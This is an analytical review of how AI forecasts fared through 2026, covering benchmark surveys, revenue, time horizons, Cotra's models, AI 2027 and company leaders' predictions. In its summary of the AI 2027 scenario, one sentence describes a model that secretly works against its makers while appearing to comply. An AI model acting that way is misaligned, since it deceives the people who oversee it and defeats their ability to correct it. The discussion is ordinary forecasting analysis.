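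The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought the tasks looked hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

The survey's timing helped the accuracy of its FrontierMath forecast. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that time, but before 2025 began, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. The accurate median of 40% depended on respondents who had seen o3's score.

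Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The good benchmark forecasts therefore give no reason to prefer 2030, the respondents' median date, to 2045, although the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that, naively, they would suggest HLMI is on track for 2030. The two groups could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing a worker.

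The 2025 survey also asked what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Some respondents who gave much higher figures expected AI's effects on jobs to alarm people.

A second survey, for 2026, closed on 25 January and has an extra question on uplift. Nobody can score it properly until the year ends.

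### Revenue

AI Digest's respondents were least accurate in their economic forecasts about the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They expected a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue (the current month's revenue times twelve) by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

An outdated starting figure explains some of the error. The survey put the companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI that was several months old. By the end of 2024, the total for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

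Other groups have made the same mistake since, as Todd's figures show:

| Forecaster | Annualised revenue of | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* scenario | The largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

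Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the slower rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks its results mostly support this, except possibly for revenue, which was higher than even the optimists had expected. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, but a company may pay for AI to try it out, or to do work it would never have hired anyone to do. Fast revenue growth is therefore good evidence that adoption is growing, but much weaker evidence that AI is replacing workers.

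### LEAP and Todd's scoring

LEAP asks its members new questions every month. Its experts include AI scientists, people in the industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and in October 2026 compared its forecasts with what had happened.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
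|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% from Todd, lower from most others | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 14% from the median expert, 23% from Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours from most, 6 hours from Todd | Over 3 hours for a model released in April |
| Working time that involves AI, end of 2025 | 4% from most | 5.7% |

By January 2025, AI Digest's respondents had a median FrontierMath forecast of 40% for the end of that year. More than six months later, most LEAP members expected less than 32% even for the end of 2026. So it was possible to foresee this progress, and a self-selected group of enthusiasts with fairly little experience did much better than a panel of eminent experts. That doesn't make the enthusiasts better forecasters in general, since the panel might have done better on a question where AI had disappointed.

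Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, failed even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The miss is real but smaller than it sounds, because the test set had only 15 problems and 33% is five of them. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than those models had together. Todd's higher figure of 53% would be eight problems. With so few problems, a single new model can easily change the score by 20 points.

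Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not the two-point rise from 10% to 12% that one might expect.

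The forecast most relevant to work was more accurate. Most of the panel thought AI would be involved in 4% of working time by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, which was within Todd's range. The median expert expects 18% by 2030, which would require the share to grow by only about 26% a year.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment by now, and it hasn't had one. But LEAP's members expect weak entry-level hiring to last. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with at most a year of experience make up 7% of new hires, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert forecasts 7.8% in 2040, while the superforecasters forecast 10%. Some members blame AI for the weak hiring, and others blame the wider economy.

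### Which group forecast best?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that allowing six to 18 months for what they said would happen in six would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

The general finding that forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress is solid. It holds for the 2022 tournament, the AI Impacts milestone in mathematics and most of LEAP's short-term questions, and different people made these forecasts in different years. The ranking of the groups is much less certain.

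Todd scored only a handful of questions, and they aren't independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. If models improve unexpectedly fast, the forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons will all be too low, so five such misses are little more evidence than one or two would be.

The choice of questions also favours optimists. Nearly everything on Todd's list rose quickly, so a person who always forecasts fast change would have done well without any special insight. On the evidence up to 2026, that person would beat someone who always expects little change on questions about what AI can do, but lose on questions about how many jobs it has replaced. Scoring only the capability questions would therefore make the optimist look like a highly skilled forecaster.

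Company leaders' forecasts are particularly hard to compare with the panel's because the leaders didn't answer the same questions. They chose what to predict and often worded it vaguely, so anyone scoring them has to decide which remarks count as predictions.

The difference between experts and superforecasters is also small and inconsistent. LEAP's two groups gave similar answers to most questions in late 2025, and where they disagreed, experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected more progress on some questions. For example, the median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

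### Why the panel still gives distant dates

In a survey in April and May 2026, LEAP's members forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The definition requires an AI system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of existing before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

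Even these dates overstate the panel's confidence. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). On the experts' figures, the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

People could watch AI solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics and still expect to wait decades for AGI, partly because the definition covers every occupation. An AI that outperformed the best accountants, lawyers and programmers would not count if it were still worse than a good hostage negotiator. The date therefore depends on the occupation where AI improves most slowly, while the short-term questions are mostly about programming and mathematics, where it improves fastest. That difference can be large, as Epoch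 AI found when it tested models on its own work. In November, no model fully met its staff standard on any of the tasks.

The question also resolves by opinion, since more than half of LEAP's members must agree that AGI exists, and they might argue about a borderline system for years. Questions like this are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. But the question had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best match for events. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, could have given nearly the same answer. The Institute corrected its account after a reader objected.

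Some of the panel's long-range forecasts are hard to reconcile with its short-range ones. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. But the panel's median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would have to take at least two and a half years. Progress might slow that abruptly, but it seems more likely that many members answered the two questions without comparing them.

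Before the survey closed, METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the older and slower pace, it would reach eight hours by early 2027. The 2030 date is therefore probably too late, which gives some reason to suspect that the AGI date is too.

But errors in short-term forecasts are not a strong reason to doubt long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how they judged long-term risks. Someone who misjudges next year's mathematics scores can still be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate. The panel's views did shift a little as AI improved. Its members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026,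 the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

People's own jobs also affect how soon they expect AI to take over most of the work. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their present job AI will be capable of doing by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said 80% or more, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's employees know what the newest models can do, but their company builds AI and has an interest in believing in it. They may well be right about their own jobs, many of which consist of programming and research at a computer, and a nurse or site manager who expects much less could also be right about theirs.

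## Trend extrapolations and scenarios

A member of a forecasting panel can name a date without explaining it. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend have to show their working, so others can later check which part was wrong. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily, estimate how fast it grows, and decide what level counts as the milestone. If the quantity is now *h* and doubles every *d* months, it will reach level *L* after

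*d* × log₂(*L*/*h*) months.

In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours. A 40-hour working week was three doublings away, which would take 21 months if the horizon doubled every seven months and 12 months if it doubled every four. The best models reached it in about ten months.

If the estimated doubling time is 20% too long, the predicted wait is also 20% too long. The target level matters less, because setting it twice as high adds only one doubling time to the wait. But forecasters are often unsure of the right level by a factor of 100, which is more than six doublings.

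### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra applied the method in the other direction in January 2026, fixing the date and estimating the level. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Starting from five hours, the result depends heavily on which years one uses to estimate the trend:

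| Years used | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | about 16 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | about 40 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | about 54 hours |

Cotra had mostly relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent pace continued. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and decided that the trend over the previous year would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven. Cotra's new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours.

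That revision probably went too far. In METR's November results, the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, which is close to what was projected in January from the four-month doubling time. Getting from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five more months at the recent pace.

Cotra's other reason to expect a jump is that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can share a month-long software project, but they can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, a team of them might be able to handle projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

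#### Ten tasks

In January Cotra also made predictions about ten specific tasks. AI had about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives Cotra's assessment of them on 13 August:

| Field | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
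| Event planning | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal would accept | Ambiguous |

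Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Mathematics was well ahead, with AI agents having settled more than a dozen open questions in a couple of months. The last prediction was ambiguous only because people doubted the agents could write up their results well enough. Event planning was roughly on track. Cotra expected a wedding to expose the agents' unreliability and poor judgment, because it involves weeks of dealing with caterers, photographers and guests.

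Some of these grades are opinions. Of the two AI models that helped Cotra with the grading, Claude Fable rated it likely that an agent had organised a birthday party without anyone documenting it, and GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed. Cotra also chose tasks that were easy to specify, and noted that this makes them easier for AI. The 30% to 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at vaguer work.

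In the same January post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. This hasn't happened. METR found in the autumn that people at Anthropic still do the most important work. Events given a 10% chance usually don't happen, so this doesn't count for much against Cotra's forecast.

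### Forecasts from 2020 to 2024

In 2020 Cotra used a much more elaborate extrapolation, known as "biological anchors", to estimate when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, and from that how much it would take to train a system of similar ability. Cotra then projected when a company could afford that much, given falling chip prices, rising budgets and better training methods. Because nobody knew how much computation training would take, Cotra averaged several guesses, including one based on all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution.

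The median date in Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast was in the early 2050s. Most forecasters now expect artificial general intelligence much sooner, although the experts on the LEAP panel still give similar dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra got the growth of spending and the fall in chip prices nearly right. The least accurate input was algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that get more out of the same computation. Cotra assumed that these made computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, while the later estimate is 3 times. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra forecast that effective computation would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

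An error that large in the growth rate greatly changes the forecast date. If the milestone needs a trillion times as much effective computation as the best system of 2020, reaching it takes about 22 years at growth of 3.6 times a year, but less than 12 at 10.7 times. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. Its median date was 2043, which moves to 2030 with corrected inputs.

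The 1.3 estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a given result had halved every 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered that figure because the study covered a narrow problem that many researchers had been trying to improve. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Cotra had written that the 1.3 estimate was the input that had received the least attention.

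A reader of the post-mortem suggested a less innocent explanation, that Cotra would have adjusted some other input if the result had looked too strange. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so Cotra had little choice. The reader pointed out that Cotra later moved the date earlier through five other changes to the model. Neither can prove the point, but any model with several inputs that nobody can measure is open to this suspicion.

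#### "What 2026 Looks Like" and *Situational Awareness*

A forecaster can also write a story about what happens each year instead of calculating a date. Daniel Kokotajlo did this in 2021 for the years up to 2026 in "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years. That is impressive for a forecast made before ChatGPT, but Alexander was working with Kokotajlo by then, and he gave an overall impression, which is easier than scoring the forecast. Kokotajlo also expected AI propaganda to matter more than it has. A Second Thoughts article quotes one of his later co-authors acknowledging that it "hasn't been as effective as feared".

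Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in 2024. He added up expected growth in computing power and algorithmic progress, and argued that the four years after GPT-4 could bring an improvement as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He concluded that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", as quoted in a two-year scorecard of the essay. He expected AI to work by then like a remote employee who joins a company, learns how it operates and spends weeks completing a project independently.

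This forecast runs for another year. On software, a horizon of about a working week is not far from what Aschenbrenner described. Models are further from matching the rest of the description. When Epoch AI gave models the context and accounts of a new hire, none met its standard for staff on any task. Aschenbrenner was still closer than most forecasters on what AI can do. In February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2033.

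### The *AI 2027* scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a sequel to the 2021 story. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They described the scenario as their best guess and said they were aiming for accuracy, not making a recommendation (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025. OpenBrain, a fictional company, trains a model that is especially good at AI research, and by the end of 2026 AI makes the company's work on algorithms 1.9 times as fast. During 2027, AI takes over coding, then AI research, and then becomes far better than people at nearly everything. These steps come within months of each other because each one speeds up the next. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scenario includes a model that secretly works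 against its makers while appearing to comply. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which the race continues.

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, or single most likely year, though many readers took it to be their median. Their medians were later. Eli Lifland, one of the five, had a median of 2030 for an AI that codes better than the best people.

#### The authors' grading

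The first grading, in February 2026, put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project had made some predictions that were easy to check:

| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
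| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In the scenario, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which would delay this until mid-2028.

The estimated pace rose to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. AI would take over coding in August 2027 at a pace of 75%, and in March 2027 at 90%. Part of the rise probably comes from a change in which predictions were counted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench Verified. It also left out some predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace, so the size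 of the effect is hard to judge.

*AI 2027* was less accurate about mid-2026 than about 2025. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority, but the authors found no sign that this had happened. The leading American companies were also less secure than the scenario predicted. The worst numerical error was on public concern about AI, which hardly rose in the survey the authors had chosen to track.

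#### The error in the graph

The score for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast used. The scenario came with a graph showing how the 80% time horizon would grow if AI took over coding in March 2027, but an error made the curve rise too fast. By February 2026, the horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve and 1.04 times the pace of the curve the model should have produced.

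The 0.66 figure is the right one for judging what the public was told, because it matches the graph people saw. The 1.04 figure is a better test of the model, but it was calculated after the growth in horizons was known, so it deserves less credit than a forecast.

Even the corrected curve now looks too fast. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours in April. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach only about 12 hours by December.

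#### Uplift

Uplift scored lowest. A critic at Second Thoughts argued that the 65% rested mainly on benchmarks and data centres, while uplift had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that the 17% mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting point. *AI 2027* was published before METR released the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The AI Futures Project now thinks uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally thought it was at the start of that year.

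This explanation is fair, and it means that uplift may have been growing at close to the expected rate. But the scenario's starting point was still wrong, and actual uplift was nearly a year behind its forecast. Uplift is the quantity that matters most for the scenario's account of 2027.

### Why the authors' timelines lengthened and then shortened

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a few milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone that matters for most office work is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

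During 2025 the authors moved these dates back. Lifland's median for TED-AI went from 2031 in April to 2035 in November, because of corrections to the original model, METR's slowdown result and early results from a replacement, the AI Futures Model. The new model simulates how computing power and research labour improve AI, and how better AI then speeds up the research. In 2026 the dates moved forward again:

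| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median for Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The main reason for the change in April was faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one. The update also gave some weight to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code, whose annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

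These medians come with a lot of uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ran only from January 2027 to April 2030.

#### The level and the curve

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the authors say perhaps no finite one would be enough. They also expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, but people disagree strongly about how much less. The table below simplifies the calculation. It assumes an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, the longest METR had measured before Claude Mythos Preview, and a first doubling that takes four months.

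| 80% horizon required | If every doubling takes four months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| One working year | September 2029 | June 2028 |
| Three working years | March 2030 | August 2028 |

The steady and accelerating curves reach a one-year horizon 15 months apart. The required horizon also matters less when the doubling time shrinks, because the last doublings take so little time. Lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by six months on the steady curve and only two on the accelerating one.

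The doublings on the accelerating curve shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029. This isn't necessarily absurd, since an AI that could handle a project of any length would have an infinite horizon. The data up to April 2026 fit both curves reasonably well, so the choice between them depends mostly on judgment.

A critic made similar points about the original model in 2025 and advised people against relying on forecasts this uncertain. The AI Futures Project answered that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that the alternative was to guess without one. A model can show which assumptions matter, but it can also make a guess look more precise than it is, as Cotra's 2020 model did when it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that are now common forecasts.

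#### Forecasting from uplift

By August the authors preferred to forecast the Automated Coder from coding uplift. They assume that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20x. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Other inputs give quite different dates:

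| Present uplift | Doubling time | Level required | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |

Anthropic's staff reported the 4x figure in the spring, and METR found the 1.2x figure for returning developers in late 2025. The method's main advantage is that the required level matters much less than it did for time horizons. Its disadvantage is that nobody has measured present uplift well. The five-month doubling time also depends on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The paper says the staff probably exaggerate, but that this would distort the trend only if the exaggeration had grown.

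The authors also made a third forecast, based on AI companies' revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The methods are less independent than this agreement suggests, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results.

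### The November 2026 update

The largest change came after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had risen from 1 to about 1.9 times the historical rate, and counted 80% of the increase. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't have this much effect until five months later, so events are ahead of the scenario on this measure.

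The scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026 applies only to work on algorithms, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.7. If algorithms account for half of all progress and computing power for the other half, making work on algorithms 1.9 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.45 times as fast, which is less than 1.7.

Progress can be five months ahead on one measure and still be behind on most of the others. The lead is also a remarkable turnaround, since a closely related measure scored 17% in February. AI improved a lot in between, but the method of estimating uplift also changed. The February estimate drew on METR's trial and a staff survey, while the November estimate was inferred from how fast one company's models had improved. Anthropic has also kept most of METR's best evidence from the public.

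The November update concentrates on a milestone between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues dated it in several ways:

| What they extended | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
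| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | mid-2028 |
| How much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| Uplift gained with each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

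Most of these estimates depend on data from Anthropic, so they could easily all be wrong together. The last one is also doubtful because even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7x acceleration by November. If METR's estimate is right, the model was probably wrong in some way, and the few runs that happened to match are not obviously a good guide to what comes next. A search for the cause reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the runs that also had a 1.2x acceleration in May moved the dates later.

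Others who shortened their timelines did not go this far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Cotra notes that simply extending the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Only six months earlier, the median expert on the LEAP panel had given 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence. LEAP's definition is also easier to meet, because an AI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional rather than the best in the world, so the two groups disagree by even more than the dates suggest.

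#### From AI research to other work

To get from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI by the end of 2027, AI has to become as good at law, medicine and management as it is at AI research within months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's assessment has no evidence about this step. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this will quickly produce AI that is good at law or management, because it might first need data from those fields that takes a long time to collect. For anyone interested in work outside the AI industry, this step is probably the weakest part of the forecast.

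Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports of uplift. If AI made each of Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, a standard model implies that the company would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40%. In the same model, that answer corresponds to an uplift of only about 1.3x and 10% to 12% faster overall progress.

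OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so 1.3x is too low for the total effect. That result still makes the 12x figure from Anthropic's staff hard to believe, unless Anthropic is far ahead. Tadepalli thinks that is unlikely, because Google's public models have recently caught up with those of its rivals. If better internal AI gave a company a decisive advantage, Google should have fallen further behind.

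### Benchmarks and real work

The best evidence that trend forecasts overstate what AI can do at work comes from inside the AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI with an extrapolation of METR's time horizons. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon Naam estimates from OpenAI's real research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

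Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same repairs. If the same ratio holds at OpenAI, its 12 minutes would equal 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, which would still leave a gap of at least sevenfold.

Naam considers several other objections, including that some of the tasks may be impossible. This could matter a lot at 80% reliability. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon would be very short even if it were good at most of the work. The 26.7-hour figure was also not measured directly. Naam's comparison is therefore better evidence that performance on real work lags behind benchmarks than it is of the exact size of the gap.

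The gap is largest where work is hard to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large software projects if a computer can easily test the result and the work needs no new ideas. Cotra likewise thought in March that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on the most precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler. Extrapolating from such projects gives a much earlier date for the automation of programming than extrapolating from OpenAI's internal tasks, even with the same formula.

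An employer can't tell from the formula which of these trends to care about. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours' August review of the year's evidence, lists rising revenue, METR's graph and an OpenAI result in mathematics alongside AI's continued difficulty running a business. A forecaster who tracked only how well AI runs a business would have had little reason to make any forecast dates earlier.

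### How far to trust the authors' grades

*AI 2027* graded its own forecasts, and chose the predictions, the measures and the method of averaging. In February it used the method that gave it 65%, although another would have given 75%. It also disclosed the error in its graph, and lengthened its timelines in 2025 when the evidence went against them. Most forecasters do less, but self-grading is still a problem, because an outsider might have given more weight to the missing changes in China and less to the scenario's safer predictions, some of which were already true when it was published.

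The forecasts for 2027 will be harder to grade because, since August, the authors have made them conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If TED-AI hasn't appeared by 2028 and companies or governments have slowed development, the authors could reasonably say the condition was not met, while their critics could just as reasonably say TED-AI would not have appeared anyway.

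## Dated predictions by company leaders and prominent researchers

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. He meant technically capable, and expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as those that involve handling objects in rough surroundings. By 1985 machines could do very little of the work people do, and in 2026 they still could not do all of it.

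Company leaders and researchers who made predictions for dates near 2026 mostly did so in interviews, posts and essays. Such forecasts rarely include criteria for judging them, so whether one counts as correct can depend on a single word, such as "may".

### Amodei on AI writing 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how it should work with other code and whether the design was secure. As long as those tasks needed a human, AI would make programmers more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks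 too, but gave no date.

Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" in the prediction and explained that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. But it also wrote that the prediction "could kill thousands of jobs", and stated in a photo caption, without the "may", that AI would be writing all code within a year.

Amodei's first deadline passed in September 2025. Just afterward, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an "F". Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, the forecast failed badly. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* puts AI's share at about 25% of Google's internal code in late 2024 and 30% of Microsoft's in mid-2025.

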